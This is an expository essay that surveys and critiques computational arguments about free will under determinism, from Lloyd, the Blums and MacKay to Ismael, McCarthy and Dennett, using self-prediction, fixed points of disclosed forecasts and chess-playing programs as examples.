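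An operating system, such as Windows or Android, decides which programs run, when to interrupt them and how much memory they get. It also has to keep track of itself, because its own work takes memory and processor time. It can carry out any computation if someone adds memory when needed. Lloyd imagines a conversation in which an operating system says that it is in charge, that it relies on sophisticated algorithms, and that it does not know what it will decide until it has run them. It crashes when the user asks whether it decides of its own free will.

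Lloyd concludes that the operating system seems to meet all the criteria for free will and behaves as if it were free. This goes further than his test, which only identifies systems that are likely to *believe* they are free. An operating system can also keep track of its own memory use without having beliefs about freedom. Lloyd grants that the operating system need not be conscious. He also grants that a programmer could wire a trivial automaton to answer yes, yes, yes and no, but says that nobody would have to believe it. Because the test is self-administered, cheating would harm only the person who cheats.

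The diner is Lloyd himself, who felt free to order anything although his wife knew what he would choose. His feeling depended on his own ignorance, not on what she knew. By Wolfram's practical criterion, she should have concluded that his order was not free. But the story is also a problem for Lloyd's explanation. His wife went by his past orders, which he knew as well as she did. He could have noticed that he always chose the same dish and predicted that he would do so again, and no theorem rules that out. If he did not know what he would order, it was because he ignored his past orders while he read the menu, not because he is hard to simulate.

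Lloyd writes that compatibilists can take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them as explaining its central illusion, that nothing determines people's decisions beforehand. He does not claim to have shown that anyone is free.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum also base their argument on the work that a decision takes, but they explain the feeling of freedom differently. Their 2022 paper, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, describes a robot whose brain is a Conscious Turing Machine (CTM). Its long-term memory consists of many processors. At each clock tick, every processor enters a small piece of information in a competition, such as an idea, a question or an answer. The winning piece goes into a tiny short-term memory, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors.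 The Blums define these broadcasts as the machine's conscious thoughts. The CTM normally uses random numbers, but the Blums replace them with numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, so that the robot is fully deterministic.

Suppose the CTM has to make a move in chess. Different processors suggest different moves, and one processor broadcasts that there is a choice to make and that it deserves careful thought. More broadcasts follow, such as "If I do this, then what?", until the machine settles on the move it considers best. That move was determined all along, but the machine could not know it without computing, which takes time. During that time it knows that it has options and that it will choose the one it decides is best. Afterwards it can describe its reasoning in general terms. It has no conscious access to most of what its processors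 did, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere, but the machine can still take credit for it because its own processors produced it.

According to Blum and Blum, the feeling of free will comes from the machine's conscious knowledge that it has choices, can evaluate them and can take credit for the decision. In a note, they reject Lloyd's claim that unpredictability produces the feeling. They say it comes from recognizing that there are choices and that selecting one requires further deliberation. A machine that has a self-model and turns left or right depending on the next digit of pi may be unable to predict which way it will turn, and so pass Lloyd's test. But if it never represents left and right as options to weigh, it does not feel free in the Blums' sense.

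Their longer paper on the machine, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), adds a mechanism for the feeling of free will. One processor maintains the CTM's models of the world and labels the CTM in those models as choosing its next move. The paper states that the theory argues only that the CTM has this feeling, not that it has free will.

The Blums nevertheless hold that a deterministic robot can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will". But they define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, so the robot's belief is false by their own definition. The robot can rightly believe that it *exercises* free will, which they define as choosing the option believed to have the greatest utility. They count such a choice as autonomous even if the robot makes it under threat of pain or death, but not if an outside operator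 controls the decision, for example through a processor whose submissions always win the competition. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) is more sympathetic to this definition of exercising free will than to their definition of free will itself.

### Apparent freedom and actual freedom

Explaining why people feel free does not settle whether anyone is free. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord made this objection to Wolfram. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, the latest version of their 2021 paper, quote his verdict that Wolfram's explanation is "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". The explanation may be right about what people can know, but a will that appears free need not be free. Bringsjord adds that Wolfram's book never hints that people's decisions are in fact free.

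The logical point is sound, but the claim about the book is harder to defend. In the introduction, Wolfram writes that people who follow definite rules "can still in a meaningful way show free will". He goes further in an endnote, *Responsibility [and free will]*. If the processes in a brain are irreducible, he argues, their outcome can seem free of the underlying rules, and it is then reasonable to regard the processes themselves as really responsible for the action. Because they are intrinsic to the person, it makes sense, in his view, to hold the person responsible. He suggests that young children, animals and the insane are less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated.

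This does not answer Bringsjord, because it infers what is really responsible for an outcome from how the outcome seems, without a premise to connect the two. It also fits poorly with Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that people are computationally no more sophisticated than many kinds of simple programs. If sophisticated computation makes people responsible, it is unclear why a child should be less responsible than an adult, or why a simple automaton should not be responsible too.

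The endnote does, however, introduce the idea that an action is free if it comes from the agent. This idea has a counterpart in experience. The survey *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* distinguishes leeway freedom, the sense of having open alternatives, from source freedom, the sense of producing the action oneself. It quotes the philosopher Terence Horgan, who says that people experience their arm as moved by themselves, not as happening to move just as they want. Failing to predict oneself could explain at most the sense of open alternatives, since someone watching a lottery draw can't predict the winning number but doesn't feel that she is producing it.

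### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller try to define what it means for a decision to come from the agent. They call this property *computational sourcehood* and introduce it with a thought experiment about a cook named John, who can make thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho.

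The thought experiment assumes that physics is deterministic and that a computer can simulate it exactly. One evening, researchers scan John's brain, body and apartment with perfect accuracy. They lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, where nothing that happens afterwards can affect them, and the computer simulates the night and the morning. John makes a Canadian omelette, and the simulation gives the same result.

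In their first version, Krumm and Müller described the simulation finishing either before breakfast or long after it. The researchers might tell John that they had his answer before he had thought of his wife, or they might invite him to the laboratory later to see the safe opened. Either way, they could say that the computer's answer depended only on the state of his apartment the night before, so his thoughts that morning had no effect on the decision. Any threat this poses to his freedom is the same whether the answer comes early or late, so Krumm and Müller conclude that the speed of prediction is irrelevant to whether John is free. This does not refute Lloyd's explanation of the feeling of freedom, in which speed matters because an answer that arrives after the decision cannot change what John knew while he was making it.

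For Krumm and Müller, what matters is what happened inside the safe. If the computer arrived at the omelette by a drastic shortcut or a completely different method, with nothing that corresponded to John remembering his wife, he would have reason to worry that his thoughts were dispensable. But perhaps every successful simulation must contain something that corresponds to those thoughts. In that case, they suggest identifying John with the functionally relevant structures in his brain rather than the matter that carries them. On this view, the safe contained another representation of John, so he was the source of the answer there too.

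Their conjecture is about universal machines, which can reproduce the output of any Turing machine from its description. Under the conjecture, for a large class of Turing machines and most inputs, a universal machine can reproduce the output only by going through exact copies of the original machine's successive states. Irreducibility mainly limits fast predictors, but this conjecture also covers very slow ones.

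A friend who knows that John always makes the omelette on his wife's birthday might still predict that breakfast from the date, without reference to John's thoughts. This is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because the friend cannot reproduce the output of every machine. But by Krumm and Müller's standard, John would have reason to worry about that breakfast.

### What Krumm and Müller proved

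Krumm and Müller did not settle the conjecture, and most of their results show how hard it is to state properly. But they found that a standard universal machine, from a 1977 textbook by the computer scientist Hennie, works as they expect. It looks up the simulated machine's next instruction, updates a coded copy of that machine's tape, and repeats. After each round, a simple decoding procedure can extract the simulated machine's complete state.

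The conjecture cannot hold for all simulated machines. A program might calculate an enormous prime number, discard it and print nothing. A universal machine could recognize this program and skip the calculation. The conjecture therefore has to exclude trivial and very wasteful programs, but Krumm and Müller do not define exactly which ones.

Defining when one machine contains the states of another is harder. One could require that a decoder, a procedure that reads the simulating machine's memory, can extract those states. But if any decoder that always finishes is allowed, the definition becomes empty. Krumm and Müller prove this with a clock machine that ignores its input and only counts its own steps. When the count reaches 500, the decoder can take the input, run John's program for 500 steps itself and report the resulting state. By this definition the clock simulates John and every other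 machine, although the decoder does all the computation. The trick works even for fast decoders, whose running time grows only in proportion to the amount of data they read.

Allowing only simple decoders causes the opposite problem, because it excludes machines that do simulate John step by step. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that encrypts all but one or two of the bits on the simulated work tape, using a key that takes at least exponential time to compute. The machine goes through all of John's states, but no simple decoder could recover them. This part of their argument is informal and depends on three stated assumptions.

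Finally, Krumm and Müller propose that the decoder must preserve structure, so that similar states of the simulated machine correspond to similar states of the simulating one. The clock fails this requirement if similarity is measured by counting changed bits and differences in time, because changing a single bit in the simulated state can require an enormously different clock reading. But they doubt that this is the best measure, and they leave a rigorous definition to future work.

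Even a proof would answer only part of Bringsjord's objection. It would show that a universal machine can't generally reproduce John's choices without reproducing his relevant states, which is a good reason to think those states matter. An incompatibilist could reply that the states followed from conditions John did not choose. The result would also apply to many programs that nobody considers agents. Krumm and Müller's aim is limited, since they mostly use the term "free agency" to avoid human associations such as praise and blame, and they treat sourcehood as only one aspect of it.

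### Azadi's derivation of undecidability from autonomy

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that unpredictability is part of what makes an agent autonomous, not just a reason it seems free.

- The agent has internal states that do not depend only on its immediate input.
- Its internal logic can generate actions that outside stimuli do not fully predetermine.
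- It can read from its environment and write to it.

Azadi's main theorem is that for any autonomous agent, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every starting state. In the proof, Azadi builds a universal Turing machine out of the agent, using its internal states as the machine's states, its decision rule as the instructions, and the environment as the tape. Determining whether the agent will ever reach a certain state is then the same as determining whether an arbitrary program will halt, which no algorithm can do for every program.

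Azadi says that the definition is not circular, because it does not presuppose any particular computational power. The wording does not, but then the theorem does not follow. A counterexample is a thermostat with a timer that turns the furnace off after twenty minutes even if the room is still cold. The timer is an internal state that does not depend only on the current temperature, and it generates an action that the temperature alone does not determine. The thermostat also measures and changes the temperature, so it meets all three conditions. In a simulated room with a hundred possible temperatures and a fixed rule for how they change, the thermostat and the room together have only a few thousand states. Anyone can therefore find out whether they will ever reach a given state by running the simulation until a state repeats.

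The proof avoids such cases by giving the agent whatever decision rule it needs and an environment that can serve as an unlimited tape. This construction comes from an earlier theorem, which also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. One of the goals in the proof is to carry out the computation of a universal machine, so the agent is universal by assumption and undecidability follows immediately. This additional premise very nearly contains the conclusion, though the definition of autonomy does not. The definition would contain it too if the "novel behaviors" that Azadi attributes to autonomous agents had to be impossible for anyone to predict.

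Undecidability also doesn't distinguish autonomous agents from other systems. The cellular automaton Rule 110 is computationally universal, but few people would call it autonomous. Azadi also adopts the term "computational sourcehood", but defines it to require that any accurate predictor preserve the essential features of the agent's computation. Krumm and Müller had tried to show that this is true of computations in general.

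Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, citing the biologist Johannes Jaeger. The theorems do not support this denial, because the agent in Azadi's model is itself a computational system, and a program with enough memory could meet every condition the proofs use.

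## The view that a choice is open to the one who makes it

Lloyd and the Blums explain why a chooser feels free, but the feeling could still be mistaken. Other writers make the stronger claim that even in a deterministic world the outcome really is open for the chooser until she chooses, and that more information could not change this.

In proposition 5.1362 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the will is free in that people cannot now know their future actions. They could know them, he added, only if causes necessitated effects in the way that premises necessitate a conclusion. This reasoning is little help with a deterministic machine, because its output does follow logically from its program, starting state and input. An argument that the machine's choice is open therefore has to work even when somebody could deduce the result.

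In a two-part 1950 paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine that obeys classical mechanics and has finite resources can fully predict its own future states. According to Fink's summary in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, every prediction has effects inside the machine that makes it, so a full prediction would have to cover those effects, and predicting them would have further effects, without end. Two machines that study each other have the same problem, because each disturbs the other and cannot calculate the disturbance without predicting itself. Popper concluded that only a predictor outside the "society of predictors" could succeed.

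In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) gives a simpler reason. A computer cannot store both a full copy of its later memory and the instructions for predicting it. A shorter description could still fit if the later memory followed a simple pattern.

According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper took his result to suggest that the universe is indeterministic. That does not follow, because a machine can be unable to predict its own future state even when its present state determines it. Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory and the brain, accepted determinism for the sake of argument and drew a conclusion about the person choosing rather than about the universe.

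### MacKay's argument

MacKay and Turing both belonged to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists who met in London to discuss brain mechanisms. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) describes a puzzle that MacKay presented to the club in about 1952. Suppose a person could use an instrument to look at any part of her own brain. She could never see some states of her visual system, because seeing them would change them. Someone else could describe those states to her in words. But words would not help with the part of her brain that stores her beliefs, because believing the description would change that part.

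MacKay developed the puzzle into an argument about choice in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He assumed that the brain is fully deterministic and that every change of belief involves a change in the brain. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take the train or the bus.

1. An observer scans Anna's brain without disturbing it and deduces that she will take the train. The observer is right.
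2. The scanned state does not include a belief in this prediction, because Anna has not heard it.
3. If she came to believe it, her brain would no longer be in the state from which the observer derived it.
4. The observer could start again from the new state, but believing the new prediction would change her brain again.
5. Before she chooses, therefore, no prediction exists that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject.
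6. The outcome is not inevitable for her, and it is up to her.

MacKay compared such predictions with the prediction that the sun will set at a certain time, which is correct whether or not anyone believes it. He said that a prediction of this kind has an "unconditional claim" to a person's assent. In a 1978 reply to the philosopher William Hasker, he explained that the claim is unconditional only if the person would be correct to believe the prediction and incorrect to disbelieve it. MacKay held that the prediction about the train has an unconditional claim to the observer's assent but not to Anna's. After she has made her choice, the observer can show her the prediction, and she will be right to believe that it was correct.

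### Why MacKay calls the indeterminacy logical

Anna cannot adopt the correct description of her brain without making it incorrect. Someone who does not know a coin's weight, by contrast, can learn it without changing it. As Fink explains, MacKay thought that neither the observer's description nor Anna's was true for everyone, so Anna was not ignorant of a fact that the observer knew. MacKay therefore called the indeterminacy logical rather than epistemic, meaning that it does not come from a lack of knowledge. He also spoke of "logical relativity", because what a person would be right to believe depends on who that person is.

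The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected that what is true for anybody is true for everybody. For example, other people can believe the statement "Anna is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday", but Anna cannot believe it while she still thinks it is Tuesday, even though it is true. MacKay replied that hearing the statement can change her mind, after which she can accept it in the past tense, whereas telling her a prediction of her choice does not settle that choice. He also proposed calling the prediction "valid" for isolated observers and reserving "true" for what everyone would be right to accept.

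This choice of words does not change the fact that the observer has predicted correctly. MacKay nearly conceded this in a later reply to John Watkins. He wrote that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction, and that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret expectations. His remaining claim is that nobody can give Anna the prediction as settled information while she is still choosing. This differs from ordinary ignorance because telling her the prediction would not remove it, but it does not mean that the future is unsettled.

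### Two places for "necessarily"

Coghill accepts MacKay's aim but argues that he commits a modal fallacy, a mistake about what is necessary. Let B be the state of Anna's brain that the observer scanned, and let A be her taking the train. The following statements look alike but have different meanings.

```
Necessarily, if B then A.
If B, then necessarily A.
```

Determinism, as Coghill models it, supports the claim that A is true in every possible world, or way things could be, where B is true. It doesn't support the claim that if B is true in one world, A is true in all of them. Everyone, including Anna and the observer, has to accept the first claim, but no one has to accept that A is necessary. So if "inevitable" means "necessary", MacKay is wrong to say that A is inevitable for the observer but not for Anna.

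Coghill's repair compares two worlds. In one, nobody tells Anna anything, her brain is in state B, and A follows. In the other, someone does, so her brain is not in state B. The law that leads from B to A then implies nothing about what she will do. Coghill concludes that taking the train and not taking it are both possible in that world, and that determinism therefore leaves her with real alternatives.

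MacKay has a defence against the charge, because he asks Hasker only whether a prediction would be correct if Anna believed it and whether it would be correct if she did not, without mentioning necessity. The repair is less convincing, because in the world where Anna hears the prediction, her brain is in a different state, C, and in a deterministic world C also leads to exactly one action. That action cannot be worked out from the law about B, but this does not make both actions possible.

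### Predictions that allow for being believed

Fink doubts the assumption in step 4 that the observer's corrections never settle. In classical mechanics a disturbance is an interaction like any other, so an observer could calculate its effects and look for a prediction that already accounts for how Anna will react to it. Fink argues that if she can receive a correct prediction in this way, her earlier lack of it was ordinary ignorance.

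Hasker had put a similar case to MacKay, in which the prediction also says that the person will believe it. MacKay agreed that she would be right to believe it, but said she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. Hasker thought this answer set a standard that no prediction could meet, which made MacKay's thesis empty. Coghill adds that if Anna's brain ensures that she will believe the prediction, she is unable to falsify it, even if it would be logically possible for her to do so.

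MacKay's answer works only for predictions whose truth depends on whether the person believes them, and many predictions are not like this. Coghill says he would never have beans with a full English breakfast. If an observer told him that he would leave them out, hearing this would change his brain, but he would still leave them out whether or not he believed it. He would be right to accept this prediction and wrong to reject it, so step 5 is false as a general claim.

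MacKay could reply that his argument still applies to a complete description of the brain. If a person in state B adds the belief "I am in state B", she is in a new state, and correcting the belief changes the state again. MacKay compared this to the howl from a loudspeaker when someone puts a microphone in front of it. But this regress shows only that repeated correction can fail. The two-line program that prints itself shows that a description need not be a full copy of what it describes. The regress alone therefore does not rule out a state that includes a correct description of itself, though it is doubtful that a human brain could ever be in one.

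### When a disclosed forecast can be right

When a system is told a forecast of its own behavior, whether the forecast stays correct depends on how the system reacts. Let f(p) be what the system does after receiving the forecast p. The forecast is correct exactly when f(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of f. If the only possible results are 0 and 1, and the system always reacts to the same forecast in the same way, there are four possible patterns of reaction.

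| Reaction | After forecast 0 | After forecast 1 | Correct disclosed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does what the forecast says | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

The man who never eats beans belongs in one of the first two rows, because there is a forecast he would be right to accept and wrong to reject. MacKay's conclusion is correct for the other two rows. A person who does whatever she believes she will do would be right to accept either forecast, but not wrong to reject it. No disclosed forecast is correct for a person who always does the opposite.

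If the results lie on a continuous scale, a forecast can be correct even when the system reacts against it. Suppose a dial can point to any number from 0 to 1 and moves to 1 minus whatever number someone predicts. A forecast of 0.2 sends it to 0.8 and is wrong, but a forecast of 0.5 sends it to 0.5 and is correct.

In separate papers in 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, argued that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Critics had claimed that such reactions must make public forecasts wrong. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, and loses a fifth of a percentage point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster announces 60 per cent, she gets 58. If the pollster instead solves p = 60 − 0.2(p − 50) and announces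 the answer, about 58.3 per cent, the forecast is correct.

Such a solution exists whenever the reaction is continuous, with no sudden jumps, and both forecasts and results stay within the same fixed limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero somewhere on that scale. If either condition fails, there may be no solution. For example, a dial that jumps to 0 after any forecast of 0.5 or more, and to 1 after any lower forecast, has no fixed point.

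An example from Syrakos shows what can happen without an upper limit. A student has to predict when a pencil will hit the ground after she drops it from one metre. She indicates her prediction by holding the pencil for that many seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so the pencil always lands about 0.45 seconds later than she predicted. The reaction is continuous, but no finite forecast is correct.

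Suppose Anna must take either the train or the bus. If she is determined to do the opposite of what anyone tells her, any forecast she hears about her choice will be wrong. But a forecast that she will take the train can probably be right, even if she hears it, when she has a heavy suitcase and hates buses.

### Ismael's counterpredictive devices

A machine that does the opposite of any forecast it is given is easy to build. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box, which she calls a *counterpredictive device*, that flashes a red light when fed the prediction "green" and a green light when fed the prediction "red". The device is consistent with determinism because it only turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs, as any deterministic computer can.

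The puzzle arises when Ismael connects the box to an imaginary predictor that knows the laws of physics and the complete past state of the universe. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence with such knowledge could foresee everything, so the predictor should be able to deduce which light will flash. But it has to feed its answer to the box, which then flashes the other light. Extra time or computing power does not help, because the prediction is always one of the causes of the flash.

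Ismael answers that determinism does not guarantee that such a predictor could exist inside the universe. Only the *total* state of the universe determines the future. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, entails a later event, because something missing from the list could exert a further force. A predictor would also have to know that the list is complete, and no one inside the universe could find that out by collecting more facts. In special relativity, what happens here a minute from now can depend on events up to a light minute away, and no signal from those events can have arrived yet. Ismael denies that those events have already happened in any objective sense, since observers in relative motion can disagree about whether they come before or after the present moment here. On Ismael's account, nothing in a chooser's causal past fixes the choice until the chooser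 makes it.

This does not explain why the predictor fails with the box. Even if the predictor knows the box's entire wiring and the box is well shielded from outside influences, no prediction it feeds to the box can be right. Ismael explains this failure separately, by what she calls interference. To predict which light will flash, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. If someone else feeds the box a prediction, the same predictor can easily work out which light will flash.

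Interference can also make a statement true. Suppose a machine has to answer the question "What answer are you about to display?" Whatever it displays is correct. Ismael sees decisions as similar, because a person cannot be wrong about what she decides when she decides it. A decision works like the third row of the table, where every forecast comes true if the system adopts it. The chooser needs no evidence about which option she will pick, and she can pick the one whose consequences she prefers. MacKay argued only that others cannot tell the chooser what she will choose. Ismael adds a reason why the chooser can settle the question herself. What credences, or degrees of belief, the chooser may have about her own acts is a separate question.

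Ismael is cautious about free will in general, but she concludes that people can override any prediction of their choices that someone reveals to them, and that this ability is compatible with determinism. She thinks the ability explains the feeling of freedom better than Lloyd's limits on computation do, and has a better claim to capture the sense in which people really are free. Even someone who could quickly simulate her own decision could look at the result and do the opposite.

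The box can also override predictions, but hardly anyone would call it free. Ismael points out that a more sophisticated system could defy a prediction only when it wanted to, for example to prove a point. That is closer to what people do, but then the system's desires and its ability to act on them are what distinguish it from the box.

### The dispute over the paradox of predictability

Philosophers call the conflict between a perfect predictor and a subject who does the opposite of whatever is predicted the *paradox of predictability*. Michael Scriven presented a version of it in 1965, and the debate revived after 2010. Takács describes the main positions. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the universe, its prediction reaches the subject, and the subject then does the opposite. If the subject never learns the prediction,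 the prediction can be correct, so in their view the paradox does not show that the subject is unpredictable in principle.

Victor Gijsbers replied that a predictor can fail even if it is outside the universe and reveals nothing. If the subject can run the predictor's algorithm, it can work out the forecast itself and do the opposite, as the contrary program does. Gijsbers based this on Turing's proof that no general method determines whether a given program will halt. Rummens objected in 2024 that this is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents.

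Syrakos also rejects the comparison with the halting problem, because that problem concerns whether a program will ever stop, while the paradox concerns an event at a known time. He is right about this difference, but the theorem about deadlines supports Gijsbers whenever the subject can finish the predictor's calculation before it has to act. Rummens and Cuypers are right about faster predictors that do not reveal their predictions.

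Takács sides with Gijsbers and extends MacKay's argument to a person who predicts himself. In his example, Peter has a computer deduce his decision P from the laws L and his brain state S, then reads the result on a monitor. Reading it puts his brain in a new state S′, and L and S′ imply a decision P′. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty. But the derivation shows only that Peter needs a new calculation. The first prediction may still be right, because P′ may be the same decision as P, as it would be with the beans.

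Syrakos thinks the paradox reveals nothing unusual about determinism. He imagines a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the nearer slot the block props up the last domino, and in the farther one it lets the domino fall. A predictor has to put the block in the nearer slot to indicate "it will fall" and in the farther slot to indicate "it will stand". Described without the word "predict", the task is either to prop up the domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. Both are impossible because the laws leave no freedom. The example counts against anyone who, like Popper, infers from failed predictions that the future is unsettled. It does not affect MacKay's narrower claim, since he assumed from the start that the laws settle what Anna will do.

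## The view that choosing is comparing options, whether or not the result is foreseeable

Lloyd, Wolfram and MacKay all link freedom to something that a chooser or an onlooker does not know. John McCarthy, Christian List and the philosopher Daniel Dennett link it instead to whether a system considers more than one action and picks one because of what it would lead to. A system can do this even if its choice is easy to foresee, and unpredictability alone does not show that it does.

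### Three moves and their scores

Suppose a deterministic program has to move in a board game. It finds three legal moves, scores each one by estimating how good the resulting position would be, and plays the best.

```
moves:   A, B, C
scores:  A = 3, B = 7, C = 5
play the move with the highest score
```

The program plays B whenever anyone runs it from the same state in the same position. Another program has only a rule for this position.

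```
if the board looks like this, play B
```

Someone watching the board cannot tell the two programs apart. But the comparing program stores A and C with an estimate of what each is worth, and those estimates affect what it does. If A had scored 8, it would have played A. The reacting program stores no scores and nothing that corresponds to A or C.

Whether the comparing program "could" have played A depends on what "could" means. In Computational Complexity's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the AI researcher David McAllester argues that it is fair to describe a chess program as considering options and evaluating consequences. Boylston Chess Club (2005) quotes his further point that the program could make a different move if "could" means that the move is a legal option. In this sense, even the reacting program could have played A. If "could" means that the program would have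 played A had A scored highest, only the comparing program could have. If it means that the same program might have moved differently in exactly the same state and position, neither program could have.

None of these answers depends on whether anyone knows the result beforehand. Suppose a programmer runs a copy of the comparing program and writes "you will play B" in a part of memory that the scoring routine never reads. The machine stores a correct forecast of its own move, but it still plays B because 7 is the highest score. By contrast, the machine that steers by the digits of pi is hard to predict even though it compares nothing. A forecast that the scoring routine did read might spoil the comparison, but that is a separate problem.

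### "I can, but I won't"

In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) asked which kinds of free will would make robots more useful. He credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four, and says that young children and rather simple computer systems can represent this thought and act on it. He distinguishes having choices from knowing about them. By his definition, an agent has choices in a situation if it can achieve several different results.

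```
Poss(P, s) = { x | Can(P, x, s) }
```

This is the set of every x that P can bring about in s. McCarthy defines "can" for a deterministic world by treating the world as a system of connected parts. Each part changes its state by a fixed rule and sends signals to others. To find out what one part can do, he disconnects its outgoing signals and replaces them with signals from outside. The part can bring about a result if some sequence of those outside signals would produce it, even if the part will actually send different ones.

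His example has three parts, which all start in state 0. At each step, part 2 adds to its state the signal from part 1 and twice the signal from part 3. Part 1's rule makes it send a 2 at the start, so part 2 goes from 0 to 2. Its state can never decrease, so it is never in state 1. But if part 1 had sent a 1, part 2 would have gone to state 1. Part 1 therefore can put part 2 in state 1, but won't. Part 3 can't, because the 2 from part 1 arrives whatever part 3 sends. The system is deterministic, yet parts 1 and 3 differ in what they can do.

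By this definition, what a part can do depends on its place in the system, not on its internal workings. The reacting program can therefore play A and C, just as the comparing program can. McCarthy admits that the definition gives strange results for people. If outside signals replace the motions of a person's joints, the person can jump over a building. If they replace the nerve signals to the muscles, the person can't do that but can still ride a unicycle without having learned. McCarthy concludes that no single notion of "can" is best. Ever narrower notions would lead to one on which people can do only what they actually do, which he considers superfluous.

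McCarthy represents the agent's knowledge of its choices with the notation Result(a, s), the situation that follows if the agent does action a in situation s. One of his rules expresses "I can, but I won't" for any action a′ that is worse than an available action a.

```
Can(Result(a, s), s) and Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s)  →  not WillDo(a′, s)
```

The symbol <good means "not as good as". In the board game, the program can play move A, but move B leads to a better position, so it will not play A.

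McCarthy thought chess programs represented too little information about their options, because they scored moves one at a time and compared only the scores. A robot that could reason about its whole set of options might detect that the set was too small and arrange to have more choices next time. It could learn from a missed chance, such as a cheap fare it could have booked yesterday, or put off a decision it did not have to make yet. Chess players reason this way when they cramp an opponent's position, leaving few moves that are not disastrous. McCarthy guessed that a program would need a more elaborate structure of choices to play as well as IBM's Deep Blue with only a millionth of the computation.

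His reason for giving robots this notion of "can" involves their ignorance of what they will decide. He argues that a program that decides by reasoning has not computed its decision in advance, so it is appropriate for the program to consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. But the definition does not refer to what the program knows, so part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 even if part 1 stores a correct forecast that it won't.

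### A branching theory inside a deterministic process

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) turned from what an agent can do to how it decides. An agent has this simple kind of free will if it first works out its possible actions and their consequences, then does the action whose consequences it prefers. A theory with only statements about Result, which give the consequences of each action, is nondeterministic because it doesn't specify which action occurs. McCarthy adds two formulas, shown here for a choice between actions a1 and a2.

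```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
```

The first formula selects an action, and the second states that the actor does it. Together they make the theory deterministic. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who will have 2 million dollars after action A1 and 1 million after A2. John prefers more wealth to less, so the theory implies that he does A1. The process still depends on the branching theory for the outcomes to compare, just as the three-move program depends on its list of moves and the positions they lead to.

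By McCarthy's criterion, free will depends on a system's internal structure. The usual tic-tac-toe program considers its choices and so has simple free will, but a program that makes the same moves by looking them up in a table does not. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs that use such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. In people, blinking is a reaction, but someone who weighs the risk of an eye injury before walking through bushes is exercising free will. McCarthy notes that comparing options is often too slow, and that people practise partly to replace it with automatic reactions.

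Structure is harder to inspect in animals, so McCarthy proposed an experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The ape trains on 32 of the 64 combinations of settings and is tested on the other 32. Memorizing the training cases would not be enough to pass, so if the ape succeeds without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it reasonable to conclude that it can predict the bounces.

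McCarthy attributes the sensation of free will to an agent's ability to introspect the stage at which it has identified its choices. The Blums later gave a similar explanation. But an agent can have McCarthy's simple free will without being conscious of it, and he said this was true of the chess programs of his time.

### Dennett's chess programs

A program can compare its options without this settling whether it could have chosen another one. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, hold that a person in a deterministic universe can sometimes truthfully say "I could have done otherwise". In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, they compare such a universe to a computer playing chess. Even if the chess programs use pseudorandom numbers for some choices, the computer plays exactly the same varied series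 of games each time someone restarts it.

Suppose that one of the programs did not castle in the twelfth game, and its programmer wants to know whether it could have. Restarting the computer won't help, because it will replay the game move for move. The programmer learns more by changing something small, such as the first number in the random series or the position of an unimportant pawn. If the program castles in some of these trials, it was able to castle but chose another move. If it never castles because of a programming error, it was unable to. A test that allows only exact repetition would count the program as unable to castle in either case.

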